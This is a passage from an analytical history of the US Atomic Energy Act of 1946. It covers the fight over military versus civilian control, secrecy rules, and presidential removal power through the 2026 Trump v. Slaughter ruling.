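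Historians have since pointed out that the bill also provided for civilian control and that its basic design came from civilians. *The New World* (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962) traces that design to Bush and Conant's proposal. The book is an official history of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created instead, and AEC officials could alter the text. But the AEC had no obvious motive to make the rejected bill look less military than it was.

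The common view of the bill as a military plot also relies on some mistakes. For example, all eight members of the Interim Committee were civilians, but the National WWII Museum describes it as composed largely of military officials. Bush and Conant had tried to keep officers off the proposed commission entirely, and even Royall and Marbury's first draft gave civilians five of the nine seats.

The opponents still had good grounds for suspicion. The War Department had produced the bill, Groves was one of its main advocates, and an officer could have served as administrator, the post with the most day-to-day power. A civilian majority that met occasionally might have done little to check a full-time general. After years under Army security rules, the scientists had little reason to assume that the administrator would be a civilian.

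Barring officers from every post would have met this objection but left most of the petition's complaints unresolved. A civilian administrator could also have made decisions without approval and kept them secret, and the President would have had no more power over the commissioners. In one respect, a general whom the President could dismiss at any time would have been more accountable than a civilian under this bill. The scientists' slogan of civilian control was easier to explain to the public than the rules for removing commissioners, but military appointments were a smaller problem than weak accountability.

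### Truman withdraws his support

Sources disagree about whether the rest of the government had approved the bill before Truman endorsed it. *The Manhattan Project* says the affected agencies had approved it. The National WWII Museum says neither the Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed proposed laws for the President, nor any other agency had approved it.

Both versions are probably too simple. Truman received the draft in August so that the agencies concerned could comment, and only the State Department objected, because it was still trying to work out an international agreement. Several agencies had therefore seen the bill without objecting, but the museum is probably right that the Budget Bureau had not formally cleared it. The bureau had good reason to want a say, since the commission would audit itself and could exempt some of its spending from detailed accounting.

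Truman then received a critical analysis from John Snyder, who directed the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, the agency managing the return to a peacetime economy. Snyder complained that the bill did not emphasise research into peaceful uses, and said that a good law would rest on scientific ideas and expertise. As support for the bill declined in late 1945, Truman withdrew his own. He had backed it within weeks of Japan's surrender on the advice of the War Department, which had written it, and he seems to have examined it closely only after the scientists objected.

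Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that the House Military Affairs Committee had meanwhile begun to overhaul the bill under pressure from many scientists' protests. The committee sent the House a revised version, H.R. 4566, with a report, *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1945* (1945), to which some members attached minority views. The House never passed the bill, although the National WWII Museum writes that it "sailed through the House". In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan had already used a parliamentary manoeuvre to hold up Johnson's version. Royall had expected military seats on the commission to speed the law through Congress, but suspicion of military control helped to stop it.

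## How Congress replaced it with the McMahon bill

The May–Johnson bill had gone to the House and Senate military affairs committees, which dealt constantly with the War Department, so the bill's opponents wanted a different committee to take over atomic energy. Vandenberg tried to set up a joint committee and failed, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Brien McMahon, a first-year Democratic senator from Connecticut, then persuaded the Senate to create its own Special Committee on Atomic Energy, and he became its chairman in October 1945.

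Wellerstein (2013) suggests in *Liminal 1946* that McMahon saw a chance to gain prominence by making atomic energy his issue. He probably did, but he also seems to have been sincere. William Lanouette reports in *Civilian Control Of Nuclear Weapons* (Arms Control Today) that McMahon called the bomb "the most important thing in history since the birth of Jesus Christ" and regarded the scientists who built it as secular saints.

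McMahon's colleagues were harder to persuade. The hearing record of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) for 28 November lists ten senators present, among them Vandenberg and Edwin Johnson, co-sponsor of the bill McMahon hoped to replace. Thomas Hart, a retired admiral, attended on 6 December. Time's *All Over Again* reported that after five months of argument the senators agreed on only one point, that the United States should keep the secret of the bomb. Scientists kept telling them that there was no secret to guard, but the senators were concerned with whether civilians or soldiers should guard it.

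McMahon had more influence over what the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy heard. Its scientific adviser was Edward Condon, one of the physicists who had protested against May's single hearing, and its special assistant was the lawyer James Newman. The senators spent most of November and December learning basic physics from scientists. They held hearings almost daily until 20 December, whereas the House committee had held two days of hearings. They heard from Groves, critics of the Army such as Harold Urey, and Philip Morrison, a physicist from Los Alamos.

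### The scientists' lobby

By then the scientists had organised. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes a movement made up mostly of former Manhattan Project workers, with groups such as the Atomic Scientists of Chicago and the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. Their national body was the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later the Federation of American Scientists. According to the National WWII Museum, it had a small office in Washington and one secretary.

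The scientists wrote to members of Congress, met them privately, testified and spoke to newspapers. Time's *The Guilty Men* reported that some even talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. The scientists also found allies for civilian control in much larger organisations: the League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Farm Bureau, a veterans' organisation and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, one of the country's two big labour federations. Supporters set up an Emergency Conference for the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy to press for legislation.

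The scientists wanted international control of atomic energy above all, and they thought foreign governments would be more willing to cooperate with an American programme run by civilians. Leaving the Army in charge, they argued, would signal that the United States saw atomic energy as a weapon to be guarded. Their other main argument was that research would suffer if scientists could not exchange their results.

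The museum quotes a legal scholar who wrote in 1948 that the campaigners were "mostly young, forceful, and hopeful men and women" facing "old and tired legislators". This description flatters the scientists, whose energy can't have been the only reason they did so well. Congress had no precedents for regulating atomic energy, neither party had an established position on it, and few members could judge the technical claims themselves. A physicist who had helped build the bomb could therefore get a hearing that an ordinary lobbyist could not.

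### The bill of 20 December 1945

On 20 December McMahon introduced his own bill, S. 1717, which Newman had drafted with Byron Miller, a government lawyer. The bill replaced May and Johnson's part-time commission with five full-time civilians and made no exception for serving officers. The commission would control the production of fissionable material and would make and store the bombs.

The greatest difference was in the treatment of information. *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a history from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, quotes the first version of the bill. One of the bill's stated purposes was a programme for "the free dissemination of basic scientific information", with "maximum liberality" in releasing related technical information. A separate section allowed anyone to circulate basic scientific information in the research fields it covered.

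McMahon's first version therefore addressed more than the October petition's complaint about generals. Full-time commissioners could follow the work themselves instead of relying on an administrator's reports, and people outside the commission would know enough of the science to criticise its decisions. But McMahon did not propose to return atomic energy to private hands.

### Groves refuses the senators

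Groves told the Senate committee that the country should keep making bombs "under complete governmental control" until there was a workable international policy, and he put the cost at $500 million a year. Time also quoted him as saying that international control would need inspectors who could go into every man's house and "nose into everyone's business throughout the world".

Neither statement was an argument for the Army. McMahon's bill also provided for complete governmental control, and the inspectors Groves described would presumably have worked for an international body. Groves did his side more harm by refusing to give the senators the secret information they wanted about the bomb. Lanouette writes that he "inadvertently made the scientists' case for civilian control".

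Groves had some reason to refuse. The project's leaders had told only seven legislators about the bomb during the war. The special committee had more members than that, and its staff included one of the Army's critics. If the size of the stockpile had leaked, for instance, the Soviet government would have learned how little it had to fear in the short run.

But the Senate had given this committee the job of deciding who should own the bombs, and it could hardly do so sensibly without knowing what bombs existed. The officer who refused was also a party to the dispute, since he had testified for the May–Johnson bill and ran the organisation that the senators were thinking of replacing. The scientists had warned in October that officials could use security rules to escape outside review. The senators had now experienced this themselves, because a man appointed to manage the project was in effect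 deciding how much elected politicians could know before they made a political decision about it.

### The case for a military share

Hearings on McMahon's bill began in January 1946. Groves objected to its weak security provisions, to the small part it gave the military, and to civilian custody of the bombs. He still preferred part-time commissioners. Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson as Secretary of War, could accept a civilian commission but wanted the armed services to have a voice in its work.

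The best argument for a military role was readiness. The scientists themselves had warned that the next war might begin with a surprise atomic attack. If so, the armed forces might need bombs within hours and would have to get them from a civilian agency that might never have rehearsed handing them over. Even in peacetime, officers could not plan operations, train crews or design aircraft properly if outsiders controlled what they knew about the weapon. This is a good case for keeping the armed forces informed and settling in advance how they would receive the bombs, but a weaker one for giving officers seats on a commission that would also decide about medical isotopes and university laboratories.

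On security, Groves could point out that nobody had drawn a clear line between basic science and the knowledge needed to make a bomb. A commission ordered to release technical information with "maximum liberality" might give away some of that knowledge before realising it. The Franck Report had argued that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years, but someone who expected no agreement with the Soviet Union would still want those years.

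### The case for civilians and open research

McMahon and the scientists appealed to the old American distrust of standing armies and to the tradition of civilian control of the military. The appeal had some force because atomic energy might transform industry and medicine as well as war. Officers running the whole field would naturally put weapons first, and they would be choosing between military and civilian uses for everyone else.

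McMahon presented the dispute as one between military and civilian control. This was politically effective but somewhat unfair to a rival bill that also provided for civilians. A civilian commission could still be as secretive as the Army.

Representative Helen Gahagan Douglas of California, who sponsored McMahon's bill in the House, denied that it would give away the secret of the bomb. She said the American advantage in weapons could only be temporary, whereas open research could keep the country ahead in science. Her reply to Groves, like his own case, rested on national strength. Secrecy would protect an existing lead for a few years, while free research might produce a new one later. Douglas's argument was harder to sell to a Congress that was growing more suspicious of the Soviet Union by the month.

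### The spy ring in Canada

In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with evidence of Soviet spying. The news broke in February 1946, and the Canadian authorities arrested 22 people. According to Wellerstein, Groves leaked information about the case to the press. Groves was not very worried about the espionage, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he thought really important. But the publicity badly damaged the campaign against secrecy.

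McMahon called a closed session with Groves, Byrnes and J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Groves had earlier refused to share secrets with Congress, but he now told the senators one that supported his case: Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents.

The affair was poor evidence for military control, since the spying had taken place while the Army was in charge of security. A stricter rule on publishing would not have stopped Nunn May either, because he did not get his information from scientific journals. But the affair undermined the scientists' claim that there was no secret to guard, since if the Soviet Union was running agents to learn about the bomb, it presumably did not know everything it wanted to know.

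Groves's confidence was also misplaced. In December 1946 Meredith Gardner, an Army codebreaker, decrypted part of a 1944 Soviet cable that listed scientists working at Los Alamos. The Army kept the discovery secret, and over the following years it led to the exposure of spies, such as Klaus Fuchs, who had done far more damage than Nunn May. Congress was therefore right to fear espionage, though the Army's system had failed at Los Alamos, where security mattered most.

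### From "dissemination" to "control"

The special committee rewrote the secrecy provisions that spring. It renamed the "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information" and replaced the permission to circulate basic science freely with a new legal category called *restricted data*. This category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, except what the commission decided could safely be published.

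An official ordinarily has to decide that a document is secret, but under the change, restricted data was secret from the start and stayed secret unless someone decided to release it. Lawyers later called such information "born secret", because the definition made no exception for a scientist who worked something out without help from the government. According to Wellerstein, the wording was the last of several awkward attempts to let the commission enforce secrecy but not make things secret, which Congress did through the law itself.

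Wellerstein writes that the spy scare led McMahon and his allies to shift their own position, so pressure from conservatives only partly explains the change. They may also have thought that conceding on secrecy would save the civilian commission. If so, they succeeded, but they gave up the part of the bill that would have made the commission easiest to criticise.

While Congress debated who should control atomic information, the managers of the Army's wartime project settled much of how that control would work in practice. In November 1945, when Groves realised that Congress would not pass a law as soon as he had expected, he asked leading project scientists to work out what could be declassified. Their system was in full operation by March 1946, and the new commission adopted it that November.

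### The Vandenberg amendment

Vandenberg wanted a civilian commission that could not ignore the armed forces. In March 1946 the committee adopted his amendment creating a military board, which the commission would have to consult on everything the board considered related to the common defence and security. This could cover almost any of the commission's work, because the board would decide whether a new reactor, a contract with a university or a shipment of isotopes to a foreign hospital had some bearing on national security.

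In a national radio broadcast that month, McMahon denounced the "militaristic oligarchy" that he said Army control would bring. Other supporters of civilian control also protested, and Vandenberg agreed to a narrower version, which the committee adopted in April. Under it, the new Military Liaison Committee would have a say only on matters it considered related to "military applications" of atomic energy.

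The final text, in the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1965), gives the Military Liaison Committee the right to be consulted and kept fully informed about military applications of atomic energy, and to make written recommendations. If the committee objects to the commission's action or failure to act, it can appeal to the Secretary of War or of the Navy. If either Secretary agrees, he can refer the matter to the President, whose decision is final.

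Members of the liaison committee still decided for themselves what counted as a military application, so the new limit was looser than it looked. But they had no veto, and could overrule the commission only with the support of a civilian Secretary and then the President. This was better than either putting officers on the commission or shutting them out, because a serious dispute over the purposes of atomic energy would go to the President, who had to answer to voters.

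Lanouette takes a darker view, arguing that the amendment undermined the idea of an independent commission and that the liaison committee soon came to dominate the commissioners' discussions of weapons policy. An obligation to consult can become a habit of deferring, especially when the people being consulted are the only customers for the main product. Whether it did depended on how firmly the commissioners and the President used their powers, which no wording in the law could guarantee.

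According to Wellerstein, the April changes satisfied the War Department and most of the bill's political opponents, who had mainly complained that it was too lax on security. The strongest remaining criticism in print came from people who wanted a more liberal law, such as the scientists who wrote for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Few legislators agreed with them by then. Truman, who had supported McMahon's original bill, accepted the amendments.

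### The votes

The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 1 June 1946, with no recorded opposition. Time reported that senators debated it for little more than two hours and made only two minor changes to the committee's version. Vandenberg called the bill "a formula against world devastation". The scientists had been furious when the House tried to rush the May–Johnson bill through, but this quick vote followed months of hearings and negotiation, and the senators who might have fought the bill had already got much of what they wanted.

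Many House members thought that the Senate had given the military too small a role, and they amended the bill to put one military representative on the commission itself. They also wanted the FBI to investigate everyone with access to restricted data, and they raised the maximum penalty to death or life imprisonment for anyone who passed it on. The House passed its version on 20 July by 265 votes to 79.

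A conference of members from both houses then had to agree on one text. Vandenberg, who had won the armed forces their liaison committee, led the senators in insisting on an all-civilian commission, and Time reported that the House backed down. The final Act reserved only one operating post for a military officer, the director of the Division of Military Application, who would work under the commissioners.

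The conference also had to settle who could patent atomic inventions. Senator Eugene Millikin, a Colorado Republican, spoke for 90 minutes in favour of the Senate's restrictive rules, defending a government monopoly more complete than most New Dealers had proposed for an industry. Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition* suggests that he may have been protecting his own business interests. Byron Miller, whose account the blog quotes, thought Millikin had studied the objections carefully and concluded that the public should benefit from a field developed entirely at its expense.

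*The Manhattan Project* says that the conference removed most of the substantive House amendments but kept the FBI investigations and the death penalty. The conferees finished on 26 July, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August.

The scientists had objected to the May–Johnson bill partly because it threatened them with up to ten years in prison. The new law allowed the death penalty, but only for people who intended to injure the United States, and only if the jury recommended it. Lesser offences required at least some reason to believe that the information would be used to harm the country or help a foreign one. A physicist who talked carelessly to a colleague was in less danger than a spy, but he still had to work out which of his own ideas he was allowed to discuss.

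In return, the scientists got nearly everything they had asked for in the commission's membership. Its members would be full-time civilians, and the commission would own the plants, the fissionable material and the bombs. A General Advisory Committee of nine other civilians would advise it on science. The armed forces gained the right to be heard and to appeal to the President, who could also order the commission to deliver bombs to them. Congress gained a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with a right to the full and current information that Groves had denied the senators.

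Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had just been lobbying in Washington for the Association of Cambridge Scientists, was still worried. "The bill is terrible but not as bad as it might have been," he told the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson in *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*. He complained that the commission would have to give all its information to the military liaison committee without seeing the military's files in return. He was mistaken, because the Act also required the liaison committee to keep the commission fully informed of the services' atomic activities. But he also expected the military to influence the commissioners strongly, and thought a great deal would depend on whom Truman appointed.

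## What the 1946 Act left to the President, the Commission and Congress

Furry was right that much depended on appointments. Truman would choose the AEC's five commissioners, its chairman, its General Manager and the nine members of its General Advisory Committee. The Senate had to approve the commissioners and the General Manager but not the advisers. In *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control*, Truman (1946) had asked for only three commissioners because he thought larger bodies unwieldy. Congress gave him five and reserved the largest decisions about weapons for him personally. The Act, as reprinted by the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, divides the work as follows.

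| Who | How they got the post | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| President | Election | Decide at least once a year how much fissionable material to produce and to what extent to make bombs; order the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces; settle disputes that the service Secretaries brought to him |
| Five commissioners | President appoints, Senate consents | Run the plants and laboratories; distribute fissionable material; license civil uses; decide which data to release |
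| General Manager | President appoints, Senate consents | Carry out whatever administrative and executive work the commissioners assign |
| General Advisory Committee | President appoints nine civilians | Advise on scientific and technical matters, meeting at least four times a year |
| Military Liaison Committee | Secretaries of War and of the Navy assign members | Receive information, make recommendations, and take objections to the two Secretaries |
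| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Presiding officers of the two houses choose nine senators and nine representatives, with at most five from one party in each group | Study the AEC's work, compel witnesses and documents, and consider all bills on atomic energy |

The General Manager had roughly the job that the May–Johnson bill would have given a powerful administrator, at about the same salary, $15,000 a year. But he had only the powers the commissioners chose to delegate, and they could watch him closely because the Act barred them from holding other jobs. The Act also did not limit the President's power to dismiss him.

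The Joint Committee could not give the AEC orders, but the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee's 18 members had a legal right to ask for information, whereas the seven legislators who knew the project's purpose during the war knew it because its leaders chose to tell them. The AEC also had to report to Congress as a whole every January and July, and it submitted the first report (Atomic Energy Commission, 1947) at the end of its first month. Congress kept one wartime practice, in that it could exempt parts of the AEC's budget from any accounting beyond the commissioners' own certificate.

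The General Advisory Committee was more powerful in practice than the table suggests. According to *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the AEC's early years, the physicist Robert Bacher was the only one of the first commissioners with a sound knowledge of the technology. The committee, which included Oppenheimer, Conant and Fermi, ranked the AEC's tasks at a three-day meeting in March 1947. It put weapons work at Los Alamos first and recommended that work on one power reactor stop until more basic studies were complete. *Atomic Shield* calls the committee's opinions at that time "almost overriding".

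Ranking bombs ahead of electricity was a choice about goals, and the Act had asked these men only for scientific and technical advice. The Act's opening section did not settle how much civilian work to give up for more bombs, although they could argue that Congress had already put bombs first by naming the common defence and security as the "paramount objective".

The Senate took its power over appointments seriously. The commissioners started work on 1 January 1947, but the Senate did not confirm them until 9 April, after a bitter debate about the chairman, David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority. Senator Homer Ferguson of Michigan called him a "social aristocrat" who believed that experts should make the important decisions in government. Whether or not this was fair to Lilienthal, it was reasonable to worry that a chairman of the AEC might hold that belief.

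### A year's bombs

The AEC could make bombs only with the President's "express consent and direction", which he had to renew at least once a year. Under the order of July 1945, by contrast, the bombing of Japan would continue unless someone stopped it.

Suppose the AEC planned to make 50 bombs in a year and the Army wanted 100. The Military Liaison Committee could recommend 100 and, if the AEC kept to 50, appeal to the Secretaries of War and the Navy. Either Secretary could then ask the President to decide, but if both thought 50 was enough, the objection went no further.

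In practice, the AEC and the Secretaries tried to agree before they went to the President. In the first attempt, described by Hewlett and Duncan, the commissioners approved a draft recommendation for that year's production on 27 March 1947. Lilienthal, Admiral Leahy and the two Secretaries had signed it by 2 April. They told Truman that the supply of weapons was not adequate for the country's security, but did not put the size of the supply on paper. They asked him to "approve continuation of the current production program" without describing the programme. They also recommended a limit on the fissionable material that could go to purposes other than weapons, but left the amounts blank.

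On 3 April, before Truman had seen this document, the commissioners brought him a separate report on the stockpile. It had a blank for the number of bombs, and when Truman reached it, Lilienthal told him the figure. It was very small, and none of the bombs was assembled. Truman was visibly shocked. Twenty months after Hiroshima, he had apparently not known how few bombs he had, even though the law required his consent.

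On 16 April, Truman read the recommendation quickly while Lilienthal supplied the missing numbers aloud, then endorsed it in the margin. He asked Lilienthal to write in the numbers and keep the document, because it was too sensitive even for the White House files. Truman had given the consent that the Act required, but more than three months into the year it covered, when the programme was already running. Still, the need for his signature had helped bring the problem to his attention.

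Three days later, Lilienthal told newspaper editors at a banquet that a well-informed public should make the important decisions about atomic energy because the issues were human, not technical. The public would have found it hard to judge the most important of these issues without the numbers he had just read to the President.

The services objected more forcefully in 1949. Tests in the Pacific the year before had proved new bomb designs, and the AEC's draft letter to Truman reported that the agency could now make more weapons than the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for in 1947. The Military Liaison Committee replied that the military requirement "should be substantially increased and extended". The committee did not need the formal appeal, because the AEC and the Secretary of Defense, who by then headed all the armed services, were sending the letter jointly. They added a phrase saying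 that the Joint Chiefs did not consider current production adequate even if it exceeded the 1947 schedule.

On 8 April 1949 Lilienthal told the committee that he did not see how he could recommend a substantial increase to the President without knowing something about the war plans behind it. He suspected that the new requirements were based on little planning. That spring the committee's chairman, William Webster, visited the AEC's plants to find out how much they could produce, and used what he learned to draw up the military's requirements. Lilienthal feared that the Joint Chiefs would present Truman with an arbitrary demand that he could not effectively challenge. Hewlett and Duncan are more sympathetic to Webster, who also had to allow for the Air Force's targeting plans and for changes in the size and design of the bombs. The AEC knew little about these difficulties.

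But that defence of Webster also supports Lilienthal's complaint. The Act required the Military Liaison Committee to keep the AEC fully informed of the services' atomic energy activities, and a plan for dropping atomic bombs seems to be one of them. If the services alone knew why they needed a given number of bombs, the President could do little more than accept or refuse that number.

Truman brought in other advisers that summer, when the Defense Department proposed a larger expansion of production. He wrote to Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, about the proposal, and the State Department joined the group reviewing it. Arneson, in *Tripartite Negotiations Chronology*, records that the Secretary of State called in his advisers on 2 August to prepare. (This was the same Gordon Arneson who had kept the Interim Committee's notes in 1945.)

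Truman also used a special committee of the National Security Council, made up of the Secretaries of State and Defense and the AEC's chairman. According to *Function of This Special Committee of the National Security Council*, its members understood that he wanted their advice before any decision on major production goals, the deployment of atomic weapons or their use. This gave him advice from outside the armed forces and the AEC, which the Act had not guaranteed. But the committee's role depended on his instructions, and a later President could do without it.

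### Fissionable material and the ninety days

Truman had told McMahon that the disadvantages of a government monopoly were "small compared to the danger" of letting anyone else own or produce fissionable material. Congress agreed, and made all such material in the United States the property of the AEC. A company that lawfully made a little plutonium in a private experiment would receive compensation, and the AEC might let it keep the plutonium in its laboratory, but the company could not own it. The rules for uranium ore were looser. Private owners could mine it, but needed a licence to sell or ship more than an unimportant quantity.

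The AEC had to distribute enough fissionable material, as far as practicable, to permit "widespread independent research", but never enough for any one applicant to build a bomb. A physicist whose request the AEC refused had more recourse than he would have had under the May–Johnson bill. The Joint Committee could demand the papers on his case, and he could go to court, because Congress made the AEC subject to judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, a new general law on how government agencies must act. A judge would probably have hesitated to overrule the AEC on security, but its officials might at least have had to explain their decision to someone outside the agency.

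Congress expected atomic energy to change industry in ways it could not foresee, and it wanted a chance to legislate before civil uses were licensed. When a civil use such as electric power became practical, the AEC had to report on it and its likely social, political, economic and international effects. The President would send the report to Congress with his recommendations. The AEC could not issue licences for that use until the report had been before Congress for 90 days. Days when either house was away on a break of more than three days did not count, so the period could not run out during a long recess. The waiting period did not apply to research or medical treatment.

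If Congress did nothing for 90 days, the AEC could go ahead. To stop it, both houses would have had to pass a law, which the President could refuse to sign. Congress still gave itself more time to consider power stations than bombs, because the President could approve a doubling of bomb production with no waiting period. But the AEC would have had to keep the Joint Committee informed, and Congress would have had to provide any extra money.

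### Restricted data

Restricted data was information that stayed secret until the AEC released it. It covered power generation as well as bombs and their explosive material. Including power is surprising because it made information about reactors secret, even though Congress hoped private companies would one day run them.

The penalties depended mainly on what the offender intended.

| State of mind | Maximum penalty |
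|---|---|
| Intent to injure the United States | Death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it, otherwise 20 years in prison and a $20,000 fine |
| Intent to secure an advantage for a foreign nation | 20 years in prison and a $20,000 fine |
| Reason to believe that someone would use the data for either purpose | 10 years in prison and a $10,000 fine |

The rules in the first two rows applied to people who acquired or destroyed the data as well as those who passed it on, while the third applied only to disclosure. Someone who gave secrets to an ally out of sympathy, with no wish to harm the United States, faced prison but not execution. The rules covered anyone who had the information, "lawfully or unlawfully", including journalists and professors who had never worked for the government. Only the Attorney General could order a prosecution, and he had to advise the AEC about it first.

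A scientist who had broken none of these rules could still lose his access to secret work. The FBI had to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of the AEC's employees and of anyone at its contractors who would see restricted data. The bureau reported its findings, and the commissioners decided whether a contractor's employee could have access. People who had worked for the Manhattan Project could keep working in the meantime.

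Congress told the AEC to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms" as far as security allowed. The commissioners therefore decided how much outsiders could know about the commission's work, the arrangement scientists had complained about in the May–Johnson bill. The Joint Committee's right to information was an improvement, but it did not help critics outside Congress.

### Who could order an attack

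Congress did not state in the Act who could order the use of an atomic bomb. According to The President and the Bomb, people often cite the Act as the only statutory basis for the President's authority to launch nuclear weapons, but the passage they have in mind is about custody. It allows the President to have the AEC hand weapons over to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary" to defend the country.

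The sentence containing "such use" is about the reason for delivering a weapon. One could also read it as authorizing the President to use weapons, since it makes him the judge of what is necessary. Congress did not specify what would happen after delivery, such as whether a general who had received a bomb could drop it on his own judgement if he lost contact with Washington. The Act also required the AEC to consult the Military Liaison Committee on subjects including the use of bombs, but neither body could order an attack.

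The President's authority to use atomic weapons therefore rested on his constitutional position as commander in chief, and on the practice that began when Marshall held back the third bomb in August 1945. The Act specified in detail who could patent an atomic invention but set no conditions on the decision to use the bomb, which had worried Franck's group most. Legislators may have thought the President's authority too obvious to write down, or doubted that they could limit him in wartime. Congress replaced the Act in 1954 but left the section on manufacture and custody largely unchanged.

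### Removal only for cause

The President could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He could not dismiss commissioners over a policy disagreement, such as believing that they kept too much secret.

Congress had used the same words in 1914 for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that Franklin Roosevelt had broken the law by dismissing an FTC commissioner without giving one of these reasons. The justices reasoned that the FTC's work was mostly like that of a legislature or a court, so its members did not have to answer to the President as the head of a department did. This reasoning fitted the AEC badly, because it owned factories and made bombs, and that work was clearly executive.

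There were still good reasons to protect the commissioners from dismissal, since a President might otherwise remove one for refusing a contract to a political friend or for finding that a favoured reactor was dangerous. But this protection also meant that voters who disliked the AEC's policies could elect a new President and still have the old commissioners.

Congress kept the loss of presidential control from the commissioners' job security fairly small. All the first commissioners' terms would end in August 1948. After that, the terms were to expire one at a time, a year apart. A new President taking office in January could therefore choose a majority of the five in a little over two and a half years. He could name a different chairman sooner, since the Act set no term for that post. Most importantly, the commissioners could not use their job security to pursue a weapons policy that he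 rejected, because they needed his consent every year.

The 1946 Act divided authority better than the May–Johnson bill, which would have protected commissioners' independence in both managerial and political decisions. Under the Act, the President made the main political decision about weapons, and the commissioners had most of their independence in the rest of the work. But deciding how much to keep secret and how hard to pursue atomic power was also political, because these were choices about goals. On these questions, the President could only try to persuade the commissioners or wait for their terms to end.

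### Hanson's dismissal and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission (AEC)* reports that many critics believed the agency had promoted nuclear energy at the expense of safety. According to the Department of Energy, the law that President Gerald Ford signed on 11 October divided the AEC into two new agencies. One of them, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over safety regulation. Congress gave its five commissioners the same protection from removal.

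President Donald Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member and former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on 13 June 2025, a date an NRC spokesperson confirmed to ExchangeMonitor (*NRC Commissioner Hanson terminated by President Trump*, 2025). The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reports that Hanson was the first commissioner a President had fired since the NRC began work in 1975. His term was due to end in 2029. The dismissal followed an executive order in which Trump criticised the NRC for failing to approve commercial reactors in recent decades.

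The e-mail dismissing Hanson gave no reason, according to NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Hanson said that Trump had fired him without cause and contrary to law. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly told NPR that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". Representative Frank Pallone replied that Congress had deliberately insulated the NRC "from the whims of any President", according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Blasts Trump for Illegally Firing NRC Commissioner* (2025). Kelly's argument is reasonable for deciding how many reactors the country should aim to build, but much weaker for deciding whether a particular reactor is safe.

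The legal question reached the Supreme Court through the FTC. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, Chief Justice John Roberts held that the FTC's 1914 removal clause violated the Constitution. He argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, so the President must be able to dismiss at will anyone who uses that power for him. Only then, in his view, are officials accountable to the President, "and the President to the people". The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

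Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarises her argument that the decision unsettled more than a century of practice, dating to the first modern independent agency in 1887. She pointed out that the Constitution contains no provision on removing such officials and that the historical evidence is more mixed than the majority allowed. She also objected to special treatment for the Federal Reserve, the central bank. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of its "distinct historical tradition".

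*Slaughter* applied directly only to the FTC, but NRC commissioners now have very weak protection from removal. The Court treated an agency as executive if it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, for instance by issuing binding rules. The NRC does this when it regulates the companies that run reactors. The Congressional Research Service thinks that members of dozens of commissions now probably serve at the President's pleasure. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports critics' warnings that the ruling could be used against the NRC.

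Roberts's argument resembles the best objection to the May–Johnson bill, that officials whom the President cannot remove are not accountable enough to voters. The argument works well for open disagreements about goals. But voters can hold a President responsible for a dismissal only if they can find out the reason for it. If Truman had been free to dismiss an AEC commissioner over the size of the stockpile, the reason would have been secret as restricted data. The commissioner would have answered to Truman, but the public could hardly have judged whether Truman was right.

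*Slaughter* does not prevent Congress from reserving a particular decision for the President, as it did when it required his annual consent to bomb production. Congress can also still influence who serves on a commission. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members for a commission to act, which would strengthen the Senate because it could refuse to confirm replacements. Under the 1946 Act, the AEC needed three of its five members for a quorum, so a President who dismissed three at once would have had no working commission until the Senate confirmed at least one successor.

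## How Britain lost its right to consent

Congress divided authority over the bomb among American institutions, although British scientists had helped to design it and Canada had supplied uranium. Roosevelt had also promised Churchill that the United States would not use the bomb without British consent. Britain still had that right on paper when Truman signed the 1946 Act, but lost it seventeen months later.

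### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed their agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943. In the text, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), they promised never to use the bomb against each other, not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent", and not to give third parties information about it unless both agreed. Because the Americans were paying for most of the work, Churchill gave up any postwar commercial benefit beyond what the President considered fair.

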